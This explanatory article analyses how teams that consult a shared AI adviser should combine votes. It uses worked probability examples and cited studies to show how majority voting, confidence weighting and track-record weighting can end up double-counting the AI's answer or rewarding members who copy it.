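*When AI Influence Helps or Hurts* (Karge, Ferguson and colleagues) adapts the opinion-leader model to panels of people with an AI adviser. Each person first chooses an answer alone. The panel then sees the AI's answer, and all members simultaneously either switch to it or keep their own. The answer with the most votes wins.

The new theorem gives a minimum probability that the right answer wins the vote. It assumes that, given the truth, people's first answers are independent of one another and of the AI's answer. It also assumes that people decide independently whether to copy the AI, all with the same probability, called the follow rate. This rate must be low enough that the right answer stays ahead on average even when the AI gives the most common wrong answer.

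In the paper's example, a panel of 50 people chooses among three answers. Each person's first choice is 30 percentage points more likely to be the right answer than either wrong one, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Without the AI, the theorem guarantees that the panel is right at least 78.9% of the time. If people copy the AI 5% of the time, the guarantee rises to 82.7%. By the same formula, it falls to 81.8% if they copy the AI 10% of the time and to 78.2% if they copy it 15% of the time, slightly below the guarantee without AI.

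These figures are lower limits, and the panel's actual accuracy may be much higher, so a lower figure doesn't prove that the panel became less accurate. But the exact formula for two options shows the same pattern. With nine members who are 80% accurate and an AI that is 95% accurate, a follow rate of 0.1 raises team accuracy from 98.0% to 98.4%, while a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 96.2%. In this model, a little copying helps whenever the AI is more accurate than a single member, because a copied answer is more likely to be right than the one it replaces. When members copy too often, an AI error usually makes the majority wrong.

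The choice of theorem affects whether AI advice appears harmful. In *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues applied the 2024 theorem directly to the same kind of panel and found that the guarantee falls as people copy more, even if the AI is always right. They attribute this to the older proof, which allows for a leader who approves every wrong option along with the right one. An AI that recommends a single answer can't do that, and the newer theorem takes this into account.

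Both papers suit workflows in which people record an answer before they see the AI's. The voting arithmetic would be the same for the drone operators, who never form a first answer, but they might follow the AI more often.

### What a large margin means

People trust an 8-to-1 vote more than a 5-to-4 vote. If members are independent and equally accurate, opposing votes cancel out and only the lead matters, so an 8-to-6 vote is as convincing as a 2-to-0 vote.

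Sharing an adviser changes how likely the majority is to be right at a given margin. The table shows this likelihood for each possible split among nine members, again assuming that the members and the AI are each 80% accurate.

| Vote | Members work alone | Members follow one AI half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | Over 99.99% | 99.4% |
| 8 to 1 | 99.99% | 96.3% |
| 7 to 2 | 99.9% | 81.5% |
| 6 to 3 | 98.5% | 50.2% |
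| 5 to 4 | 80.0% | 43.7% |

When members use the AI, a 6-to-3 majority is no better than a coin toss, and a 5-to-4 majority is usually wrong. After a correct cue, eight or nine members typically answer correctly. A close vote therefore suggests that the AI was wrong and that some members resisted it.

A team can better judge how reliable a majority is if it knows which answer the AI gave. In this example, a six-to-three majority is right only 42% of the time when it agrees with the AI, compared with 99.7% when it disagrees. Accepting the AI's answer only when at least seven of the nine members support it would raise the team's accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%, still well below the 98.0% it could reach without the AI. To set this threshold, the team would also need good estimates of the follow rate and of how accurate the members and the AI are.

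In the example, a unanimous vote is still strong evidence, but much weaker than it looks. Nine independent members would all be wrong on about one question in two million, while nine members who share the AI are all wrong on about one in 500.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, found a similar effect in simulations with a more general source of correlation. They gave each adviser a hidden score that combined one random component shared by the whole panel and another unique to that adviser. An adviser answered correctly if the score fell below a cutoff, which they set so that each adviser was right 70% of the time. They simulated 400,000 questions for each panel size and level of correlation. The simulated advisers represented AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to people.

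| Panel of 14 advisers | Unanimously wrong | At least two votes on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 question in 20 million | 95% of questions |
| Correlation of 0.2 between scores | 1 in 2,000 | 82.5% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between scores | 1 in 66 | 63% |

Correlation thus made the panels look more united but their unanimous answers less trustworthy. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which unanimous answers are wrong. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent members of the same accuracy would split. Fewer splits than expected may be a sign of correlated errors, although easy questions can also reduce splits.

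The simulations measured only unanimous wrong votes, not smaller wrong majorities such as 11 to 3. The correlations in the table apply to the hidden scores, not the votes, so they can't be compared directly with Karge's.

### The case for majority voting

Correlated errors do not always hurt a majority vote. Sasahara and colleagues give an example with three advisers. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on another 30%, and all are wrong on the remaining 20%. If each pair is right equally often on that 30%, each adviser is right on 70% of questions, and their answers have a correlation of about 0.52. Their majority is right on 80% of questions, compared with 78.4% for three independent advisers of the same accuracy. The correlated advisers do better because two wrong advisers never outvote a correct one.

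A more general argument for majority voting is that it works well when a team knows little about its members. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) studies people who see private evidence and then choose between two answers somewhat at random. The stronger the evidence, the more likely they are to choose the answer it favors. The number λ describes how consistently they follow the evidence. When λ is zero they guess, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the favored answer.

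The researchers judged each voting rule by its regret, or how much worse it does than the best rule someone could choose if they knew exactly how the members' evidence relates to the truth. They proved that majority voting has the smallest worst-case regret when members are noisy enough, meaning that λ is below a limit that depends on the size of the team. With teams of one or two, any amount of noise is enough.

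Noise in members' votes strengthens the case for majority voting because it makes a few dissenting votes less informative. If members were perfectly consistent, one person might vote against the rest only after seeing conclusive evidence, and the best rule would follow that person. A lone dissent from a noisy team is more likely to be an accident. For a team of five with very consistent members, Huang and colleagues found that a more complicated rule had lower worst-case regret than majority voting.

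They also show that noisy members can make a better team than perfectly consistent ones. In their example, experts advise whether to buy a stock, and their evidence is either mildly or strongly against it. Consistent experts say "sell" in both cases, so a team of them is right 75% of the time, whatever its size. A noisy expert is right only about 71% of the time but sometimes says "buy" when the evidence is mild. Those votes help indicate how strong the evidence is, and a team that combines them in the best way is right slightly more than 75% of the time.

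Huang and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-4o-mini, a now-outdated language model, on 500 multiple-choice math questions. They varied its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. A single answer was most accurate at the lowest temperature, but the most common of three or five answers was more accurate at higher temperatures.

The theorem assumes that each member's private evidence is independent of the others' given the truth and that all members are equally consistent. A misleading cue shown to everyone violates the independence assumption, and Huang and colleagues leave correlated members and deliberate deception to future research. They also compare majority voting only with rules that use the number of votes for each answer, so their result doesn't show that majority voting is safer than a vote weighted by confidence or past accuracy.

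## Confidence weighting when the AI has changed how sure people feel

Majority voting fails when most of a team accepts a misleading cue, but confidence weighting can still succeed if the members who reject the cue are more confident than those who accept it. Suppose one drone operator recognizes a target despite a blue marker and reports 95% confidence, while colleagues who saw little and trusted the marker report 60%. With log-odds weights, the first operator outweighs seven such colleagues. But the AI may also have changed how confident each operator feels.

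### Where confidence helps

When people have separate evidence, weighting their votes by confidence can work better than majority voting. Meyen and colleagues had groups of three students judge sequences of colored disks. Real groups and simulated confidence-weighted teams both chose the coin that the three students' combined evidence favored in 76.2% of trials, compared with 66.7% for simulated majority votes. The gap arose partly because the researchers designed two of the four kinds of trial so that one student with strong evidence should overrule two with weak evidence.

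The students' confidence followed their evidence fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.73 between the confidence they stated and the confidence the disks justified. They were somewhat overconfident when the evidence was weak and underconfident when it was strong. Groups tended to treat members more equally than log-odds weighting would, and the best-fitting model of this tendency raised each log-odds weight to the power of 0.67. A student who is 76% sure should have about 29 times the weight of one who is 51% sure, but in this model has only about nine times as much.

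Confidence can also help a team combine human and AI judgments. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) used 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. Each pair contained a genuine abstract and a version in which GPT-4 had changed the results. The researchers asked 171 neuroscience experts to identify the genuine abstract in three pairs each and to rate their confidence. Three versions of Llama 2, a now-outdated language model, judged all the pairs. Each model chose the abstract whose wording it scored as more predictable, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

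The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much weight to give each teammate's confidence. For each pair of abstracts, they fitted the weights on the other 99 pairs, so the model was never tested on answers used to fit it. The language models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three language models.

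Yáñez and colleagues name two conditions for this success: humans and models were both more accurate when they were more confident, and they found different questions difficult. The experts had also answered without seeing the models' choices, so an AI error could not affect their answers or their confidence. The researchers chose questions on which the models had only a small lead, because a much stronger model might gain little from a human teammate.

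### Questions that most people get wrong

Even without an AI, people can be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had worked alone and took the more confident person's answer to each question, as confidence weighting does in a team of two. Koriat first adjusted the confidence ratings so that habitually confident people would not dominate.

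Choosing the most confident person's answer worked on a visual task in which people looked for the odd item. In 19 simulated pairs, the more confident person's answer was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Choosing the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9%.

Koriat then used tasks that included many misleading questions. People judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area. He separated the questions that most people got right from those that most got wrong.

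| Whose answer the pair uses | Questions most people got right | Questions most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident member on each question | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Better member overall | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Less confident member on each question | 79.2% | 31.9% |

When the questions were misleading, following the more confident member on each question was worse than following either member throughout. Following the less confident member would have worked best, but a team would need to know in advance that the question was misleading.

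Koriat explains the reversal with a model in which people recall a few clues about a question, choose the answer that most of them favor, and feel confident if the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on similar clues. Suppose 70% of the available clues about Australia's capital point to Sydney, and each person recalls three at random. About 78% of people will choose Sydney, and 44% of them will have recalled three clues that all point to it. Of the 22% who correctly choose Canberra, only 12.5% will have recalled three clues that agree. The people who are wrong will therefore be more confident on average.

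*Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports this pattern in about 20 tasks. But those experiments used an unusually high number of misleading questions. In Science News' *Two heads sometimes better than one*, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig says that experimenters often pick questions on which common knowledge misleads people. Confidence is still a good guide overall in fields where most people are right about most questions.

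Discussion doesn't necessarily help. In Koriat (2015), *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, 40 pairs of students judged lines individually and then agreed on an answer. Discussion improved accuracy on questions that people usually got right, but on those they usually got wrong, it reduced accuracy and made the students surer of their mistakes. Both effects on accuracy were larger than those of taking the more confident answer. A second experiment with geography questions gave similar results. Other research has found that a good argument can overcome a confident error when someone can demonstrate the right answer, as in a logic puzzle, but the students couldn't do that in these tasks.

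A misleading AI cue could create the same problem on questions that people would otherwise get right, much as wrong information from other people pushed accuracy below 50% in the experiment described earlier. If people treat the AI cue as another clue, those whose own clues agree with its error will feel surest, and those who resist it will feel less sure because their clues conflict. Koriat didn't test AI cues, so this is a prediction from his model.

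### How an AI's confidence spreads

An AI can affect people's confidence without changing their accuracy. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues asked 20 people to allocate limited medical resources to cities in a simulated pandemic. After two rounds alone, each person worked with one of two AIs. The two AIs made the same decisions, but one reported confidence 10 percentage points higher than the other. The person and the AI chose separately, and the choice of whichever was more confident became the team's decision. The person then saw the AI's choice and confidence.

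People who worked with the overconfident AI gradually became more confident, but their decisions did not improve. Their confidence was also unrelated to how well they performed. The teams nevertheless did equally well with either AI. One possible reason is that the person's confidence rose along with the AI's, so the AI's answer did not prevail much more often when they disagreed. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

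The rule failed more clearly in a second experiment with 20 other people, in which one AI imitated the decisions and confidence of the earlier participants. Teams with this AI performed better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Nijjar and colleagues think this happened because neither partner's confidence depended much on the quality of the decision. The human-like AI reported somewhat lower confidence in poor choices, but evidently not low enough for the rule to work well.

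*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied the same effect in 270 people who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of 80.4%. When working with the AI, people still gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so they could not copy its confidence on that question.

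People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's during the middle stage and stayed closer after the AI was gone. Their own accuracy averaged about 64% and did not change significantly. Telling people after each question whether they had been right reduced the effect. Their confidence was significantly closer to the AI's in the last stage than in the first only when they did not get this feedback.

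Every participant worked with an AI, so practice may explain part of the change. Nijjar and colleagues' experiment helps here because it compared two AIs that differed only in their confidence. Together, the two studies make it likely that people adopt some of an AI's confidence, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

If every member's log-odds weight rises by the same factor, the team's answer does not change, but the team becomes too sure of it. Doubling the weights, for example, turns 60% confidence into 69% and 70% into 84%. The answer can change when some members adopt the AI's confidence and others do not. A person who is right 64% of the time should have a weight of 0.57. If that person reports 80.4% confidence instead, their weight rises to 1.41, almost two and a half times that of an equally accurate colleague who reports 64%.

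The opposite problem arises if everyone reports roughly the AI's confidence. Their votes would then have nearly equal weight, so confidence weighting would work almost like majority voting. Li and colleagues measured how close people's average confidence was to the AI's, so their results don't show whether people were still more confident on easy questions than on hard ones.

### Advice and agreement

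Receiving advice from an AI can raise people's confidence even if the AI doesn't say how confident it is. In Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 300 people planned events such as a camping trip, and those randomly assigned to receive an AI-written plan became more confident in their own planning. In an earlier experiment, 200 people could choose whether to ask for advice, and the researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

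Better performance can make people overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4. Anyone weighting votes by confidence would need to know who had used the AI, because the same stated confidence could mean different things with and without AI help.

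Agreement among several AIs has a similar effect. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, people rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after reading the AIs' advice. When all three or all five AIs agreed, average confidence rose by 0.34 to 0.51 points, depending on the task and the number of AIs. When one of three AIs disagreed, average confidence fell by about 0.2 points. When five AIs split three to two, it fell by 0.6 points on the income task and 0.4 points on the reoffending task.

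Some of these changes make sense, because unanimous advisers were more often right than divided ones. But the published averages combine correct and incorrect advice, so they don't show how sure people felt after a unanimous error. People often abandoned correct answers after such errors. If they also became more confident, as people did on average, confidence weighting would have given them more influence.

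AI material that everyone reads can also make confidence weighting more useful if it presents both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about science and technology. Human judges stated their answer and confidence before and after the debate. Individual accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and the accuracy of confidence-weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were also more reliable. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

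Confidence can still be useful when everyone has seen the same AI input, as it was in a weighted vote among judges who had all read the same debate. Unlike a misleading cue, which presents only the wrong answer, a debate always includes a case for the correct one. People can then base their confidence on how the arguments compare instead of on how sure one AI sounds.

### Counting the AI once per member

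Confidence weighting can fail even when the AI has distorted nobody's confidence and every member is perfectly calibrated. Each member's confidence already includes the AI's evidence, so adding up their weighted votes counts that evidence once for each member.

Let *A* be the AI's log-odds of being right. Let *s*ᵢ be the log-odds from member *i*'s private evidence, positive if it supports the AI's answer and negative if it opposes it. Assume that the AI's evidence and each member's private evidence are all independent given the truth. By Bayes' rule, a member who uses both sources correctly has log-odds of *s*ᵢ + *A*. If *n* members vote with these weights, the total is

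$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i+A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i+nA$$

The team has *n* pieces of private evidence but only one from the AI, so the correct total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i+A$$

To correct the vote, the team must subtract (*n* − 1)*A*. Without the correction, it will reject the AI's answer only if the members' *average* private evidence against it is stronger than *A*. With it, their *combined* evidence has to be stronger than *A*, which is much easier in a large team.

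In one example, an AI is 80% accurate and five team members each have private evidence that is 70% accurate. On a particular question, all five have evidence against the AI's answer. Each member weighs odds of 4 to 1 for the AI against odds of 7 to 3 for their own evidence, and sides with the AI at 63% confidence. This confidence is correct for any one member considered alone. In 1,000 questions, the AI would be right and the member's evidence wrong on 240, and the reverse would happen on 140, so the AI would be right in 240 of the 380 disagreements, or 63%.

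The weighted vote treats the five members' confidence as independent. Multiplying their odds, each 12 to 7 in the AI's favor, gives a 94% probability that the AI is right. But this counts the AI's advice five times, and each member's own evidence suggested that the AI was wrong. Counting the advice once, along with all five members' evidence, gives a 94.5% probability that the AI is wrong.

The same error occurs when the members' evidence is divided. The table shows the probability that the AI is right under each calculation.

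| Members with evidence against the AI | Share of questions | Confidence-weighted vote | Counting the AI once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | Over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 99.99% | 98.1% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 99.96% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 99.8% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 98.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 93.7% | 5.5% |

The uncorrected vote always follows the AI, so the team is right 80% of the time. If the AI's evidence counted only once, the team would reject the AI's answer whenever four or five members had evidence against it, and would be right 88.1% of the time. Without the AI, a majority vote of the same five people would be right 83.7% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer therefore raises each member's accuracy from 70% to 80% but lowers the team's from 83.7% to 80%.

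Adding more members of the same kind would not help. Each would side with the AI even when their own evidence opposed it, so a team of 50 would be as accurate as a team of five. Opposing evidence makes members less confident, but the vote still counts 63% confidence in the AI's answer as support for it.

The correction is easy to calculate but requires knowing the AI's accuracy and how much each member relied on it. If the AI reports a different confidence on each question, *A* also varies by question. If the members' private evidence overlaps, for instance because they all saw the same blurred image, the corrected total still counts some evidence more than once.

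### How much weight people give the AI

Giving an AI too little weight can partly offset the double counting. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, stated their confidence, saw an AI's advice and answered again. The analysis covered 315 workers and 389 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The AI was GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both now outdated.

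The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help, but Kong and colleagues estimated that the workers gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight it deserved. When GPT-4o's answer differed from their own, the workers followed it about 70% of the time. A rule based on their stated confidence and the AI's accuracy would have selected GPT-4o's answer about 92% of the time.

The AI's evidence can overlap with what an individual worker already knows. A worker who reasons from the same textbook principle as the AI may treat its answer as independent confirmation. Kong and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that workers ignored this overlap completely, but could not estimate precisely how much they allowed for it. They also found little overlap, about 7% of the AI's evidence for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. In their model, a worker who ignores overlap and gives the AI 28.5% of the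 proper weight can be worse off with an AI than without one only if the overlap exceeds 86%.

Teammates' judgments can overlap because everyone in a team can receive exactly the same AI answer. If each of *n* members gives that answer a fraction *b* of its proper weight, the vote counts it *nb* times. If *b* is 28.5%, three members count it 0.86 times and four count it 1.14 times, so a team of either size would give the AI roughly the right weight by accident. Nine members would count it 2.6 times. Subtracting the full (*n* − 1)*A* would be a mistake because it assumes that every member gave the AI its full weight.

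In the example with five members, this caution would reverse the result. Each member would trust their own evidence and reject the AI's answer with 61% confidence. The weighted vote would then give a probability of about 91% that the AI was wrong, close to the correct 94.5%. The team would decide better even though each member would be making worse use of the AI.

A team can't count on this happening. The 28.5% estimate is an average from people who answered first and then saw the AI's advice, and it comes from their final answers, not their final confidence. Other people may trust an AI more, particularly if they don't first form their own answer. Even these workers, who gave the AI's evidence little weight, accepted most of the GPT-4o answers that differed from their own, because many of them were unsure to begin with.

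### Confidence on the questions the AI gets wrong

Consider only the questions on which the AI is wrong. Let *q* be the share of members who answer correctly, *w*ᵣ their average weight, and *w*ₑ the average weight of the members who answer incorrectly. A large team using confidence weighting will usually be right if

$$q\,w_r>(1-q)\,w_e$$

If everyone has the same weight, this means more than half of the members must be right. If only 40% are right, their average weight has to be more than 1.5 times that of the others. When the misled members all report 70% confidence, those who resist the AI need to report just over 78%. When the misled members report 90%, the others need to report more than 96%.

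Good calibration over all questions does not guarantee this. Suppose 20 members each have private evidence that is 85% accurate, and the AI is 80% accurate. Since their own evidence is better, they never change their answers. They only adjust their confidence, reporting 96% when the AI agrees with them and 59% when it disagrees. Both figures are perfectly calibrated.

When the AI is wrong, about 17 members will still be right, but each will report only 59% confidence because the AI gave a different answer. The three who are wrong will report 96% because the AI gave the same wrong answer. The three have a combined weight of 9.4, compared with 5.9 for the 17, so the wrong answer wins.

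Over many questions, a team using confidence weighting would repeat about 60% of the AI's errors and be right 88% of the time. A majority vote of the same answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The AI has not changed any votes, and the members' average calibration would look normal. The problem is visible only when right and wrong answers are compared separately on the questions the AI got wrong, where members who are right report lower confidence than those who are wrong.

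## Performance weighting when past accuracy was borrowed from the AI

Performance weighting sets members' weights by their past accuracy and ignores how sure they feel. An AI can therefore affect the weights through members' accuracy, though not through their confidence. A member who copied a good AI while the team was keeping score will have a good record, whatever their own skill.

### Estimating weights from a track record

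To estimate members' weights, a team needs questions with known answers. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) used data from 315 people who sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven types on a phone app. Three quarters of the pictures they saw were training images, and the app revealed the correct answer after each one. The others were test images without feedback, and participants didn't know in advance which kind they were judging. The researchers used each person's accuracy on the training images to weight their votes on 1,511 test images, each of which had 21 to 25 votes.

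The simplest weight was the person's accuracy itself. Another extended the log-odds formula to seven options. Someone with accuracy *a* chooses the correct type with probability *a* and, if their mistakes are spread evenly, chooses any particular wrong type with probability (1 − *a*)/6. The lead that their vote gives one type over another is therefore

$$w = \ln\frac{6a}{1-a}$$

A person who guesses at random is right one time in seven and gets a weight of zero. To avoid infinite weights, the researchers treated accuracies above 98% as 98% and those below 2% as 2%.

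| Whose votes count | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| One person, chosen at random | 56.9% |
| The person with the best training record | 78.0% |
| Everyone, equally | 78.2% |
| Everyone, weighted by accuracy | 79.6% |
| Everyone, with log-odds weights | 79.6% |
| The seven people with the best training records, equally | 80.3% |

Weighting votes by accuracy gained 1.4 percentage points over equal votes, or about 21 more correct images. Participants differed widely in skill, but the gain was small because the two methods gave different answers on only 3.5% of the images. Accuracy reached 79.0% when the weights also accounted for which lesion types each person tended to confuse. Hasan and colleagues note that such detailed estimates can be noisy when a person has judged few images.

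*The hybrid confirmation tree* likewise describes equal voting as surprisingly hard to beat, since it requires no estimates that could be wrong. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014), however, found that even very inaccurate estimates of workers' reliability can greatly improve results, but the system it studied also used those estimates to assign tasks to workers.

Participants in the skin lesion task saw no AI cue, so their training records reflected their own judgment. The log-odds weights were still based on the assumption that people made independent mistakes. Hasan and colleagues point out that people may rely on similar visual features, but could not easily measure the resulting correlations because participants had judged different images.

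### How copying earns a high weight

Suppose a team of five has an AI adviser that is right 90% of the time. Two members always copy the AI, and the other three ignore it and are each right 80% of the time. After a long series of scored questions, the copiers have 90% records and the others have 80% records. Log-odds weighting gives the two copiers a combined weight of 4.39 and the other three a combined weight of 4.16. The copiers therefore win every vote, even when the other three all disagree with them.

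| | Performance weighting | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (90% of questions) | 100% | 99.2% |
| AI wrong (10% of questions) | 0% | 51.2% |
| All questions | 90.0% | 94.4% |

With performance weighting, the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. A majority vote can overrule the AI when all three independent members disagree with it. This happens on 51.2% (0.8³) of the questions the AI gets wrong and 0.8% of those it gets right, so when all three disagree with the AI, they are right about 88% of the time.

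The copiers' records are accurate, since they were right on 90% of questions. The problem, as with confidence weighting, is that the vote counts the AI's answer once for each copier. If the team counted the AI only once, with a weight of 2.20, the three independent members could overrule it by agreeing, and the team would do as well as with a majority vote. Majority voting works here only because the copiers are a minority. With three copiers out of five, it would also repeat every AI error.

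Performance weighting does even worse if the AI becomes less accurate after the team has set the weights. This could happen if the questions change or someone starts using the AI to deceive the team. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, the weighted vote is right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a majority vote.

Members can improve their accuracy record by copying only some of the AI's answers. Someone who is 60% accurate alone but follows the AI 80% of the time will be right on 84% of questions. This is higher than the 80% record of a member who works alone, although the partial copier is right on only 12% of the questions the AI gets wrong.

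Copying of this kind may be common in online work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used a language model for a paid summarizing task. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44% of 155 surveyed researchers said they had observed language model use in data they collected from online workers. Both studies concern written responses, so the rates could differ for multiple-choice questions.

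Records can mislead in a similar way when forecasters have already seen the outcomes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models to estimate the probability of events from a prediction market. Models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on events settled before their training data ended, probably because some of the outcomes were in that data. On events settled after every model's training data ended, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Weights based on the original ranking would have favored some of the wrong models.

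### Scoring members on the AI's errors

The most direct way to tell copiers from skilled members is to look at the questions the AI got wrong. In the five-person team, the copiers are right on none of these questions and the others are right on 80%. But the team can't use these scores directly as its weights, because the copiers' log-odds would be minus infinity and the team would reject any answer they gave, including the 90% that are right.

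The team instead needs two figures for each member. Let *h*ᵢ be the probability that member *i* gives the AI's answer when the AI is right, and *g*ᵢ the probability that they give it when the AI is wrong. The ratio of the two shows how much a member's agreement with the AI says about whether the AI is right. If there are two options, the AI's accuracy is *a*, and members answer independently given the truth and the AI's answer, then Bayes' rule gives the total

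$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}+\sum_{i\text{ agrees}}\ln\frac{h_i}{g_i}+\sum_{i\text{ disagrees}}\ln\frac{1-h_i}{1-g_i}$$

The team should accept the AI's answer if the total is above zero. The first term counts the AI's evidence once, however many members repeat it. The table compares these weights with the ones members would get from their overall records.

| Member | Overall record | Weight from record | Weight when agreeing with the AI | Weight when disagreeing |
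|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 90% | 2.20 | 0 | Never disagrees |
| 60% accurate alone, copies 80% of the time | 84% | 1.66 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 80% accurate, works alone | 80% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The partial copier's agreement with the AI adds almost no evidence, because they would probably have agreed anyway. Their disagreement counts as much as that of someone who is 60% accurate, because they disagree only when they have used their own judgment.

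*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar pair of measures, a hit rate for following correct advice and a false alarm rate for following incorrect advice. It separates people's general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. When the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, accepting more advice improves their performance, so a member may have a high overall score only because they are willing to follow the AI.

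To calculate both figures, a team needs the correct answers, a record of what the AI told each member, and enough questions that the AI got wrong. If the AI is 90% accurate, 100 scored questions will include only about ten AI errors. On ten such questions, a member who gets 80% right on average has a 12% chance of scoring six or fewer, while one who gets half right on average has a 17% chance of scoring seven or more. With a 99% accurate AI, the team would need about 1,000 scored questions to collect ten errors.

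A team could plant additional wrong AI answers among its test questions to see who checks them. But members might catch an obvious planted error and still miss the subtle mistakes the AI really makes.

### Scoring answers given before the cue

Another solution is to have members answer before they see the AI's answer, and to score those first answers. Every scored question then provides evidence about a member's own skill, even if the AI never errs. For this, the team needs the correct answers and a reliable record of each member's first answer.

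Suppose the two copiers are 80% accurate alone, like their colleagues. All five members then have the same weight. If the team applies these weights to answers given after the cue, the result is a majority vote, which is right 94.4% of the time. The team can do better by combining the five first answers and adding the AI as a separate voter with a weight of 2.20. The AI's answer then loses only if at least four members oppose it, and the team is right 96.8% of the time.

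First answers also show how readily members give up their own view. Someone who is 80% accurate will disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about 26 of 100 questions, so the team can see a fair number of decisions to switch or stay. But the AI is right in about 18 of those 26. If AI errors are rare, the team will learn how often a member switches, but not whether they resist when the AI is wrong.

People may also put less effort into a first answer if they expect to revise it, which would make them look less skilled than they are. Some tasks, such as the drone operators', leave no time for a first answer.

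### Updating weights after each error

A team that learns the correct answer after each question can keep its records up to date. In the five-person example, suppose the copiers were right on 90 of the first 100 questions and the AI then makes two errors in a row. The copiers' records fall to 90 out of 102, and their combined weight falls to 4.03. If the other three members' records stay at 80%, they can now overrule the copiers.

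A long record makes the weights slower to change. If the copiers had been right on 900 of 1,000 questions, the AI would have to make 13 errors in a row before the others could overrule them. The team could respond faster by using only recent questions, but chance would then affect the weights more. Over 20 questions, an 80% accurate member's score typically differs from their true accuracy by about 9 percentage points. A 90% accurate AI has a 12% chance of making no errors in 20 questions, which would give its copiers a perfect record.

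Updating the weights helps only if the AI gets worse. If it keeps making one error in ten questions, the copiers will still score near 90% and win every vote. Further scoring will not correct this, because the team already had the copiers' accuracy right. A deceiver could exploit this by spacing out misleading cues so that the copiers' scores stay high.

### Models of copying and hostile workers

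Companies that pay many people to label data often don't know the correct answers, so they have to estimate workers' reliability from their answers alone. Scoring workers by how often they agree with others would again favor the copiers. In the five-person team, each copier agrees with the other members 80.5% of the time on average, compared with 71% for each independent member. Carro and colleagues mention the consistency of a person's decisions as another substitute for past accuracy, but copying can increase that too.

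A standard method is the Dawid–Skene model, which gives each worker a table showing how likely they are to report each answer for each possible true answer. An algorithm guesses the correct answers, uses them to estimate each worker's table, uses the tables to improve its guesses, and repeats until the estimates settle. The model assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so agreement that comes from copying can raise their estimated accuracy.

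Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested whether such methods can detect workers who copy a language model. In real datasets of human labels, they replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who submitted GPT-4's answers, random answers or usually the most common answer. The Dawid–Skene model identified cheaters well when few of them copied GPT-4, but did much worse as their share rose toward 20%.

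The researchers' alternative requires the AI's answers to at least some of the questions. It takes questions on which the AI gave the same answer and checks whether two workers' answers match more often on the same question than on two different ones. Two people who look carefully at the same item tend to agree more than the AI's answer alone would explain. Someone who copies the AI shows little or no such extra agreement with other people, and so scores close to zero.

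Zhang and colleagues calculated how often each method would score a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater. On a task where people compared two AI-written responses, the average was 85% for the new method and 68% for Dawid–Skene. The advantage was smaller, at 4 to 6 percentage points, for three kinds of labels on social media comments. The new method worked best when the requester sampled answers from the same AI that the cheaters had used. A team with an official AI adviser should be able to do this easily, because it can record every cue.

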